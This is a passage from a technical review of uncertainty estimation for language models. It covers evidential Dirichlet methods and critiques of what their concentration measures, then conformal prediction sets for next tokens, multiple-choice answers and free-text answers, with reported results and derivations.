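Chun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on RACE and OBQA. They first trained it on each dataset's training questions, then used the validation questions to adapt every method. Their main tests use AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than ECE. AUPR measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a random score would get an AUPR of about the model's accuracy. In the table, "confidence" ranks answers by the highest mean probability and "concentration" ranks them by $\alpha_0$. All figures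 are percentages.

| Method | RACE accuracy | Confidence | Concentration | OBQA accuracy | Confidence | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.54 | 97.05 | – | 87.07 | 96.94 | – |
| Belief matching variant | 84.94 | 91.70 | 87.86 | 80.27 | 85.62 | 76.69 |
| IB-EDL | 86.00 | 96.20 | 92.70 | 81.60 | 94.33 | 83.10 |
| Dirichlet meta-model | 89.07 | 96.76 | 95.20 | 87.20 | 95.30 | 93.46 |
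| ETN | 89.69 | 97.60 | 96.00 | 88.80 | 97.15 | 94.57 |

The belief matching variant came last on every measure, and ranking OBQA answers by its concentration did worse than chance. This does not contradict VID's good calibration in the tests by Li and colleagues, because the two studies used different training data and measures. Chun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a small adaptation set leads to overfitting.

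ETN had a slightly higher AUPR than softmax, but part of the difference could be due to the softmax baseline being a less accurate model. Rescaling can't change which option ranks first, so ETN's accuracy of 88.80% on OBQA must be that of the model it started from. The softmax baseline was apparently fine-tuned again on the adaptation questions, and its accuracy fell to 87.07%.

Confidence ranked answers better than concentration did for all four Dirichlet methods on both datasets. ETN's confidence also distinguished RACE and OBQA questions from MMLU questions better than its Dirichlet-based measures did.

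### Vacuity and the number of options

An evidential model should have higher vacuity on unfamiliar questions, because it has less evidence about them. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on OBQA and using vacuity to distinguish OBQA questions from those in other datasets. IB-EDL reached an AUROC of 0.93 for ARC-Challenge and 0.95 for ARC-Easy, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures resulted mostly from a wrong setting. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that the released code treated ARC questions as having five options, although 99.5% of them have four. Since vacuity is $K/\alpha_0$, using $K = 5$ instead of 4 raises it by a quarter at the same concentration. The code used the correct value of 4 for OBQA, so only the unfamiliar ARC questions looked more uncertain than they were.

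McNamara reran the code with both settings. The table gives the AUROC for telling each dataset from OBQA.

| Dataset | Original loss, five options | Original loss, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| CSQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU maths | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

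CSQA questions have five options, so McNamara matched them to OBQA by removing the questions whose answer was E. This also changes the set of questions, which makes the CSQA drop harder to interpret. The ARC comparisons don't have this problem.

When every question has four options, vacuity barely distinguishes OBQA from ARC, another set of science questions. It distinguishes the maths questions fairly well, so it may respond to larger changes of subject. McNamara's own implementation of IB-EDL gave a lower AUROC for maths, 0.723. Each figure comes from a single training run.

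That implementation also shows that the vacuity varied little. Multiplying the ARC-Easy vacuities by 1.25 and changing nothing else raised the AUROC from 0.545 to 0.972. This means an OBQA question's vacuity was more than 25% higher than an ARC-Easy question's in only about 3% of pairs.

McNamara reproduced competitive ECE and log loss for IB-EDL and does not dispute that it improves calibration, but raises a wider problem with multiple-choice tests. In an image classifier, evidence for "cat" always concerns cats, whereas option B means something different in every question, so it is unclear what a given amount of evidence for B represents.

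### Why training fixes the concentration

The belief matching loss has the same optimal concentration for every training input, however many labels the input has. Adding up the losses for a single input shows why.

Suppose an input occurs $n$ times in the training data, and a fraction $p_k$ of its labels are class $k$. If $q$ is the network's Dirichlet for that input, the belief matching losses add up to

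$$L = n \left[ -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log z_k] + \lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\bigr) \right]$$

The flat Dirichlet has a constant density, so the KL term equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)]$ plus a constant. Taking out the factor $\lambda$ gives

$$L = n\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[ \log q(z) - \log \prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k^{p_k/\lambda} \right] + \text{constant}$$

The product inside the logarithm is, apart from its normalizing constant, the density of a Dirichlet with parameters $1 + p_k/\lambda$. The whole loss is therefore

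$$L = n\lambda\, \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1 + p/\lambda)\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

This is lowest when $q = \text{Dir}(1 + p/\lambda)$. The fractions $p_k$ add up to 1, so the concentration at the optimum is $K + 1/\lambda$. The factor $n$ scales the divergence without moving its minimum.

The exact posterior under a flat prior would have a concentration of $K + n$. Applying the penalty once per distinct input, with $\lambda = 1$, would restore that posterior, $\text{Dir}(1 + np)$, as the optimum.

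*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) shows that the vacuity at this optimum is $K/(K + 1/\lambda)$ for every input. It depends on the choice of $\lambda$ and does not shrink as the data grow.

Counting repeats would not solve the problem in practice, because most photographs and long texts occur only once. What matters is how many similar examples the network has seen. Carlotti and colleagues estimate this with a separate model of how densely the training inputs are packed around $x$. If $d(x)$ is that density, $N$ the total number of training examples and $\hat p(x)$ an ordinary classifier's probabilities, their Dirichlet has parameters

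$$\alpha = 1 + N\, d(x)\, \hat p(x)$$

when the prior is flat. The concentration now grows with the amount of nearby data. On CIFAR-10, this method told familiar images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.966, about the same as an ensemble's 0.963. Without the density model, AUROC fell to 0.50. All the tests used images or the spectra of stars and galaxies. For text, someone would have to estimate a density over passages, and the result would depend on what counts as a similar passage.

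### What single labels can reveal

The problem extends beyond belief matching. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined whether minimizing a loss can train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Two ways to score a distribution $Q$ over lists of probabilities illustrate the difficulty.

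One way to score a Dirichlet output is by its mean, using the loss $-\log \mathbb{E}_Q[z_y]$. Distributions with the same mean get the same loss, whatever their concentration.

The other way is to average the loss over $Q$, as belief matching does with $\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log z_y]$. If the true class probabilities are $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \log z_k\right]$$

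The expression in brackets is lowest at $z = \eta$, so the loss is smallest when $Q$ puts all its weight on that one list. Minimizing the loss alone would therefore drive the concentration to infinity, however few examples the network had seen. A KL penalty keeps the concentration finite, but its value then depends on the penalty's weight.

In 2023 the same three researchers extended the argument to scoring rules in general. They concluded that no scoring rule based only on observed labels rewards a network for accurately reporting its uncertainty about the class probabilities, in the way that a proper scoring rule rewards accurate class probabilities.

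Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard for faithfulness in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* If a network were retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size, its predicted probability for an input would vary, and a faithful Dirichlet would have the same spread as those predictions. They found that evidential methods generally fail to reproduce this spread, and that the uncertainty these methods report has at best a relative meaning. A lower concentration may indicate that one input is less familiar than another, but its absolute value has no fixed interpretation.

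Evidential methods can still be useful, because the loss determines the ideal output for training inputs but not a real network's output for unfamiliar ones, where the concentration can fall. Shen and colleagues interpret these methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs and conclude that they can work well in practice despite measuring uncertainty poorly. In belief matching, the logarithm of the concentration is $\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, the negative of the "energy" that some detectors calculate from an ordinary classifier's logits.

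In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the concentration sometimes also distinguished between classes, especially in BERT-type language models. They attribute this to a bias linked to misclassification, and suspect that the KL term mixes uncertainty from ambiguous data with uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

### Replies from defenders

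Chun and colleagues accept that their method's benefits are mainly empirical, and that their success with a single scaling factor may reflect limitations in how evidential models are trained. They reply that consistent improvements across datasets and models are what matters in practice. This is a reasonable argument that the method improves rankings and the calibration of the means, which the critics' results do not rule out, but it doesn't support interpreting the concentration as an amount of evidence.

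Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, offer a theoretical defence. They treat the list of class probabilities as a hidden variable and derive a loss from the evidence lower bound, much as Joo and colleagues did for belief matching. Their loss penalizes evidence for every class, whereas the original evidential loss exempts the correct one. They keep the squared error and justify it by assuming that labels equal the probabilities plus Gaussian noise. They also replace the last layer with one that limits how much evidence the network can assign to any class.

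Tang and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and tested whether the uncertainty identified images of other tissues. The two changes together gave an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.30 for the original evidential loss. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the original method usually gave the unfamiliar images more evidence than the familiar ones.

Tang and colleagues also claim to justify the 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. They prove an upper bound on the expected loss on new data that grows with the sum of the prior parameters. But they require each prior parameter to be at least 1, so the bound favours 1 only because it is the smallest value allowed. A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee better results, and R-EDL, which replaces the 1 with an adjustable number, was better calibrated than the original loss on five of the six datasets in the Llama 3 tests.

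The variational derivation explains where the loss comes from, but the objection about counts still applies. Tang and colleagues add the KL penalty once per training example, so the number of times an input occurs cancels out, as it does in belief matching.

### Counting strings in two novels

Wang tested directly whether concentration reflects how often something appeared in a model's training data. The test used small transformers trained to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* or *Emma* from the previous eight. Contexts this short make it possible to count exactly how often each string occurs in the training text. The models had separate outputs for the mean and the concentration, so either could change without the other.

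Wang proves that the result about counts holds for any loss that treats every training position alike, including ordinary log loss, the digamma term and KL penalties. If the network is flexible enough to fit the output for each string independently, its best output depends on which characters follow the string and in what proportions, not on how often the string occurs. A real network's outputs could still depend on counts indirectly, for example because rare strings receive fewer training updates.

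Concentration had almost no rank correlation with count after Wang removed what the model's confidence and entropy (the spread of the predicted probabilities) could explain. With the digamma term and the original KL penalty, which leaves out the correct class, the correlation was 0.024 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.010 on *Emma*. A version with belief matching's penalty, which covers all classes, gave −0.010 on *Moby-Dick*.

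The concentration also matched the theory. The *Moby-Dick* text has 54 distinct characters, and the weight $\lambda$ rose to 1 by the end of training, so the predicted concentration is $54 + 1/1 = 55$. The median in the belief matching version was 55. Without any KL penalty, the median was 22,061, as expected, because the data term always favours higher concentration.

A weight of 1 is far too large for good predictions. For 54 classes, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.001 to give the observed character a target of 0.95. With the original KL penalty, accuracy on *Moby-Dick* fell from 47% to 39%. But a badly chosen weight does not explain the lack of correlation with counts, because the correlation was only 0.015 even without a penalty.

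Wang then trained models explicitly to predict the counts. The main loss was ordinary log loss plus the squared difference between the logarithms of the concentration and a target, which was the count plus a small constant. A fifth of the distinct strings had no count labels, though they still appeared in the training text. On these strings, the correlation rose to 0.173 for *Moby-Dick* and 0.211 for *Emma*, a real but modest association.

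The table compares this trained concentration with entropy. The first two rows give the AUROC for detecting strings that never occurred in training. The other two give the error rate under deferral, where a model answers only the cases it is most certain about. This error rate is averaged over every possible share of cases answered, and lower is better.

| | Entropy | Trained concentration |
|---|---|---|
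| Detecting unseen strings, *Moby-Dick* | 0.493 | 0.759 |
| Detecting unseen strings, *Emma* | 0.487 | 0.763 |
| Deferring errors, *Moby-Dick* | 0.306 | 0.534 |
| Deferring errors, *Emma* | 0.251 | 0.475 |

Entropy was no better than chance at detecting unseen strings, because a new string can be just as predictable as a familiar one. The trained concentration did much better, but it was almost useless for deciding which predictions to trust. It scored about 0.53 on the *Moby-Dick* model, and deferring at random would have scored about the same because the model was wrong about 53% of the time. When Wang used validation data to choose how to combine the two measures, the best weight for concentration was zero. Many mistakes occur on familiar strings that have several plausible continuations, and a count does not identify these.

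Further tests suggest that the trained concentration doesn't measure how often a particular string appeared in the training text. Wang added eight extra copies of 150 passages to that text and retrained the models. For strings that had originally occurred once, the target for the logarithm of the concentration rose by 0.82. The models' output rose by only 0.016 for strings with count labels and 0.002 for those without. In a test with random strings, models learned the counts they were given but could not predict counts for other strings. With real text, the network probably estimates how common strings of a similar form are.

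Wang also tried a target based on how well simple letter statistics from the training text supported the model's prediction. Combining the resulting concentration with entropy improved deferral slightly on *Moby-Dick*, from 0.297 to 0.295. Using the letter statistics directly gave 0.240, so the network did not learn most of the useful information in them.

These experiments used very small models and only two novels. Exact counts also become less informative as contexts get longer. With contexts of 16 characters instead of eight, 97% of the test strings had never occurred in training, and the correlation with counts fell to 0.041. The prompts given to large language models are far longer, so nearly all of them would have a count of zero. A useful target for these models' concentration would have to measure support from similar text or related facts rather than exact matches.

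## Conformal prediction over the next word and over answer choices

Unlike the Dirichlet methods, conformal prediction needs no change to the model or its training. It is simplest when the model picks from a fixed list, such as the tokens in its vocabulary or the options of an exam question.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The user first chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for sets that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The user also chooses a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which measures how badly a candidate $y$ fits the model's prediction for the input $x$. The simplest is one minus the candidate's probability:

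$$s(x, y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$$

The next step is to run the model on $n$ held-out examples, called the calibration set, and compute the score of the correct answer to each. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold:

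$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

If the calibration set consists of 99 positions in various texts, each with its true next token, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.90, the prediction set contains every token with a probability of at least 0.10. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", the set would contain "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33) and "your" (0.15) but not "that" (0.08). A set can have at most ten tokens at this threshold. If no token reaches 0.10, the set is empty, which always counts as an error.

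The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. The new example's true token then has a score that is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, if there are no ties. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100, which has a probability of 90/100. The same argument for any $n$ gives

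$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With fewer than nine calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank $k$ is larger than $n$, so the set has to include every candidate.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Even if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain the true next word 90% of the time, but they would be large random samples of the vocabulary. A better model makes the sets smaller without changing the rate.

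### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. Sets that always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second have exactly 90% coverage. Guaranteeing 90% for every possible input is impossible without further assumptions. If the groups are known in advance, calibrating separately on each gives each group its own guarantee but requires enough examples from all of them.

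The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. A user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it produces may be higher or lower. Let $F$ be the distribution function of the true token's score, so that the coverage at a threshold $\hat{q}$ is $F(\hat{q})$. If the scores are continuous and the examples independent, the values $F(s_1), \dots, F(s_{99})$ are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest of 99 such numbers has a known distribution:

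$$F(\hat{q}) \sim \text{Beta}(90, 10)$$

The beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two classes. This one has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 101}$, or about 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples sufficient for most purposes, which gives a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

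### A Bayesian reading

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, ask what a user can conclude from the particular calibration set they have. The 99 sorted calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into 100 intervals, and a new score falls into each with some unknown probability. If the scores are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution, these 100 probabilities follow the flat Dirichlet, $\text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)$. This follows from the random sampling, so no one has to choose the flat Dirichlet as a prior, unlike in belief matching.

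The set misses the truth when the new score falls into one of the ten intervals above the 90th score. The error rate is therefore the sum of these ten intervals' probabilities, which follows Beta(10, 90) and has a mean of 0.1. Split conformal prediction picks the lowest threshold at which this mean is no more than $\alpha$. Snell and Griffiths instead require the error rate to be at most $\alpha$ with high probability, such as 95%. With 99 examples, the 95% requirement moves the threshold from the 90th to the 95th smallest score and raises average coverage to 95%.

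For plain coverage, one could get the same threshold directly from the beta distribution. The Bayesian version is more useful when errors come in degrees, as when a set of labels for a photograph misses some of the objects in it. Let $\ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$ be the sorted losses on the calibration examples and let $\ell_{(n+1)} = B$ be the largest possible loss. Snell and Griffiths then use the random quantity

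$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\, \ell_{(i)}, \qquad (U_1, \dots, U_{n+1}) \sim \text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)$$

For any prior consistent with the data, the probability that $L^+$ stays below a given level is provably no greater than the probability that the average loss stays below it. Using only the mean of $L^+$ gives conformal risk control, the standard extension of conformal prediction to graded losses.

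Snell and Griffiths compared conformal risk control with the 95% version of their own method on photographs, using 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration examples each. Conformal risk control exceeded the target loss in 43.8% of splits, and their method exceeded it in 5.1%. The average set grew only from 2.93 labels with conformal risk control to 3.04 with their method. Their method still assumes that later data come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

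### Adaptive prediction sets and top-p sampling

One minus the probability is the score that gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets contain the truth too often for easy inputs and too rarely for hard ones. Adaptive prediction sets use a different score, the total probability of all candidates at least as likely as $y$:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, p(y' \mid x) \,\ge\, p(y \mid x)} p(y' \mid x)$$

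In the textbook example, the scores are 0.44, 0.77, 0.92 and 1. A threshold of 0.95 would again include "all", "the" and "your". The two scores differ more when the model is very uncertain. If 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.02, a cutoff of 0.10 leaves the set empty, while an adaptive set would contain most of them.

Text generation already uses sets of this kind. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. With $p = 0.9$, a common choice, this set would contain the true next token about 90% of the time if the model's probabilities were accurate. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested this on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

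The models were run on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and the adaptive score of the true token was computed at about 246,000 positions. For every target rate, the threshold had to be higher than the rate itself, which means the models were overconfident. Larger models were moderately more overconfident.

Ravfogel and colleagues then sorted the positions into ten groups by entropy and calibrated a threshold for each. The models were most overconfident when entropy was lowest. This happened especially when the true token was a function word, because the models put too much probability on a few such words. Conformal nucleus sampling computes the entropy at each step and uses the matching group's threshold in place of a fixed $p$.

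This hardly changed the quality of the text. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, the 350-million-parameter model scored 0.933 with the new method and 0.920 with ordinary top-p sampling. On BERTScore, another similarity measure, it scored 0.840 with the new method and 0.843 with top-p sampling.

The finding about size may be specific to Wikipedia. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) tested two OPT models on web text, apparently also with $p = 0.9$. The top-p sets contained the true token 89.1% of the time for the 350-million-parameter model and 89.5% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both models were close to calibrated on that text, and the larger one was no worse.

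### Large vocabularies

Adaptive sets can become very large when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the threshold is 0.985, a few likely tokens have a total probability of 0.97, and every other token has a probability of 0.00002. The set must then include about 750 of these unlikely tokens to reach the threshold.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) studied this problem with Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The model predicted the first token of the answer to reading comprehension questions. They calibrated on 3,000 questions and tested on 2,000, with a target coverage of 90%. To shrink the sets, they removed about 200,000 tokens that were special symbols or had never received a probability above 0.00001 in a separate sample. They also divided the logits by a temperature of 0.1.

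| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adaptive sets | 91.2% | 847 |
| Fewer tokens | 90.8% | 142 |
| Temperature of 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 |
| Both changes | 89.7% | 4.3 |

The improvement looks large, but Kotla and Kotla chose the temperature on the calibration set itself, so the calibration scores are no longer exactly exchangeable with new ones. This probably matters little, because they chose from only five temperatures.

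The coverage of 76.4% is harder to explain. The conformal guarantee holds at any fixed temperature, and with this many examples coverage should be within about two points of 90%. That test must have had an error, such as reusing a threshold from a different temperature.

The reported probabilities are also inconsistent. An average of 3,247 tokens per question had a probability above 0.00001, so the tokens ranked below 1,000th must have had a total probability of at least 2.2%, but Kotla and Kotla report 0.031%. Their study illustrates why large vocabularies are a problem for adaptive sets, but it is weak evidence that the solution works.

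Even a small set of tokens may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located".

### When a model continues its own text

In all these tests, the model predicted the next token of human-written text. Even in this setting, exchangeability is doubtful because each word depends on the words before it. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their calibration with only one token from each sentence, which removes most of this dependence, and got similar thresholds.

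The guarantee weakens further when a model writes freely. Its input then includes its own earlier tokens, and this text can drift from the human text used for calibration. Cao and colleagues found this drift when they measured rising entropy in long passages. There is also no true next token to compare with, so coverage cannot be measured directly.

Errors also accumulate over a sequence. *COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier method that extends a list of partial texts one token at a time and drops those that fail a conformal threshold. If each step has 90% coverage, the guarantee for a sequence of $L$ tokens is only $0.9^L$, or 12% for 20 tokens. Each step would need about 99.5% coverage to guarantee 90% for all 20 tokens.

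Their method, CoVeR, sets the thresholds for all steps together, so that at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the calibration sequences pass every threshold. It also groups tokens with similar score distributions and gives each group its own thresholds, because a single threshold suited to common tokens could exclude correct but unusual continuations.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error rate is, with high probability, at most $\alpha$ plus some terms that shrink as the calibration data grow. They describe the resulting coverage as independent of the sequence length, but this is only true in the limit of unlimited data, because the extra terms add up over the steps. For a group with $n$ calibration examples, one of these terms is

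$$\frac{3 \log(3/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails for that group. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it adds 0.024 per step, or 0.48 over 20 steps. A target of 90% would then guarantee no more than 42%. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much better CoVeR does in practice than its bound.

Ulmer and colleagues respond to the drift by recalibrating at every token. They first run the model on human text and store two things for each position: its hidden state $z_i$, the internal vector from which the model computes the next token's probabilities, and the adaptive score $s_i$ of the true token. During generation, they find the 100 stored states closest to the current state $z$ and weight them by distance:

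$$w_i = e^{-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2 / \tau}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which the normalized weights $\tilde{w}_i$ of all neighbours with $s_i \le q$ add up to at least $1 - \alpha$. If every $w_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold for 100 examples. If the current state is unlike anything in the store, the weights are close to zero. If they total less than 9, the normalized weights cannot add up to 0.9, and the set expands to the whole vocabulary.

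The method builds on a theorem about data that are not exchangeable, which gives a weaker guarantee:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example $i$ and that of the new example. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the normalized weights add up to 0.95 and every distance is 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 85%. In practice nobody knows these distances, so the size of the loss is unknown. The theorem also assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but here they do. For both reasons, the method has to be tested empirically.

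Ulmer and colleagues set a coverage target of 90% and measured coverage by giving the models human text. The table shows results for a 400-million-parameter German-to-English translation model and for the 350-million-parameter OPT model on web text. Set size is the average share of the vocabulary included in the prediction set.

| Method | Translation: coverage | Translation: set size | Web text: coverage | Web text: set size |
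|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 92.1% | 48% | 89.1% | 5% |
| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 99.1% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.3% | 17% | 94.3% | 17% |

The nearest-neighbour method produced much smaller sets than conformal nucleus sampling, which included nearly every token. But the nearest-neighbour method missed the coverage target by almost seven points in translation. On web text, plain top-p sampling came within a point of the target with sets less than a third as large. The nearest-neighbour sets were also still large, at 17% of the vocabulary, or more than 8,000 of OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens.

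The method's main advantage appeared when Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the models' internal vectors to imitate unfamiliar data. On web text, top-p sampling's coverage fell as the noise increased, while the nearest-neighbour sets grew and kept coverage close to the target. But random noise is only a rough substitute for the drift in a model's own writing, and in free generation, text quality was about the same with all the sampling methods.

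### Multiple-choice questions

Exam questions suit conformal prediction much better than running text does, because each question is a separate example with one correct answer and the model can reply with a single token. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, on 16 subjects from the MMLU exam. They applied a softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D, averaged the probabilities over ten prompts and used one minus each answer's average probability as its score. For each subject, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

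Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The table gives the average number of options in a set for five of them.

| Subject | Set size at 90% | Set size at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Sets made without any model provide a baseline for these sizes. Leaving out one of the four options at random in 40% of questions gives 90% coverage with an average of 3.6 options. For 80% coverage, the average is 3.2. In chemistry and formal logic, LLaMA-13B did no better than this baseline. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 1% and 7% across subjects, but in the hardest subjects they contained almost no information about which option was right.

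Set size still helped predict accuracy, which was highest when the set had one option and fell as sets grew. In most subjects, sets with one option were right about 90% of the time, although marginal coverage doesn't guarantee this for any particular set size.

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which violates exchangeability. When they used thresholds from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%. Coverage fell less between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

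A small average size is not the only thing that makes sets useful. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that the step from one option to two is especially costly, because a person may then have to make the decision. They designed a score that aims to keep down a combination of how often this happens and the average size:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(|C(X)| > 1\bigr) + c\, \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

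Suppose the four options have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and $c = 0.5$. Adding the second option brings a penalty of 1.5, made up of 1 for no longer having a single answer and 0.5 for the larger size. It adds a probability of 0.33, so the penalty per unit of probability is about 4.5. Adding the second and third options together brings a penalty of 2 and adds 0.48, or about 4.2 per unit. Because this ratio is lower, the second and third options get the same score, and the set goes directly from one option to three. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, the new score increased the share of sets with a single answer, sometimes by over 20%, with little effect on the average size.

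Set sizes also depend on how many options a question has. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions with a coverage target of 90%. One variant removed information essential to the answer, and another added an option to abstain. Adding the option generally enlarged the sets more than removing the information did. Machcha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty. Part of the increase may come from having another option to include, much as a wrong option count inflated vacuity in the tests of evidential models. The small effect of removing information is more worrying, because it suggests that models often remain confident even when essential information is missing.

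Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release their token probabilities. Researchers can instead ask a model the same question many times and use the share of replies that choose each option, as in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025). The coverage guarantee still applies, because it holds for any score. In that paper's tests, stronger models reached the same coverage with smaller sets.

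Such scores may be at least as good as token probabilities. *Uncertainty aware LLM*, a review of more than 106 studies, found that methods without logits tended to get closer to the target coverage, and with smaller sets, than methods that use logits. Differences in models and tasks between studies could explain some of this. Counting replies also works when there is no fixed list of options, so it can be used to build conformal sets of whole answers.

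## Conformal sets of whole answers

For a multiple-choice question, the conformal procedure checks every option against a threshold and keeps those that pass. This requires a complete list of candidates and, for each calibration question, one correct answer whose score helps to set the threshold. Free text has too many candidates to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens. It also has no single correct answer, since even a question about the capital of France has many correct replies.

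Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) developed the first conformal method for free text in *Conformal Language Modeling*. They replaced the single correct answer to each calibration question with an admission function $A$, which returns 1 if an answer $y$ is good enough and 0 if not. The method draws answers from the model, rather than going through a list, and adds them to a set until the set probably contains an acceptable one.

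If every sample independently had the same known probability $p$ of being acceptable, the chance that $k$ samples all fail would be $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.3$, seven samples would bring this below 10%. But $p$ is unknown and differs from question to question, so the decision to stop sampling has to depend on the samples themselves.

### Growing the set

The method repeats four steps, each time with a new sample:

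1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a minimum.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's confidence score has reached a target.

If the confidence score never reaches its target, sampling ends after a fixed number of draws, which was 20 in all the experiments.

Quach and colleagues use the model's probability for the whole answer, adjusted for length, as the quality score. They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They try three measures of the set's confidence: the highest quality in the set (Max), the sum of the qualities (Sum), and the number of samples drawn so far.

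Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the minimum quality is 0.1, the maximum similarity is 0.5 and the target for the sum of qualities is 0.7. The first sample, "Sydney", has a quality of 0.30 and enters the set. The second, "It's Sydney", has a similarity of 0.67 to the first, so the program discards it. It also discards the third, "Melbourne", whose quality is 0.04. The fourth, "Canberra", has a quality of 0.45, which raises the sum to 0.75, so sampling stops and the user sees "Sydney or Canberra".

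### Choosing the thresholds by Learn-then-Test

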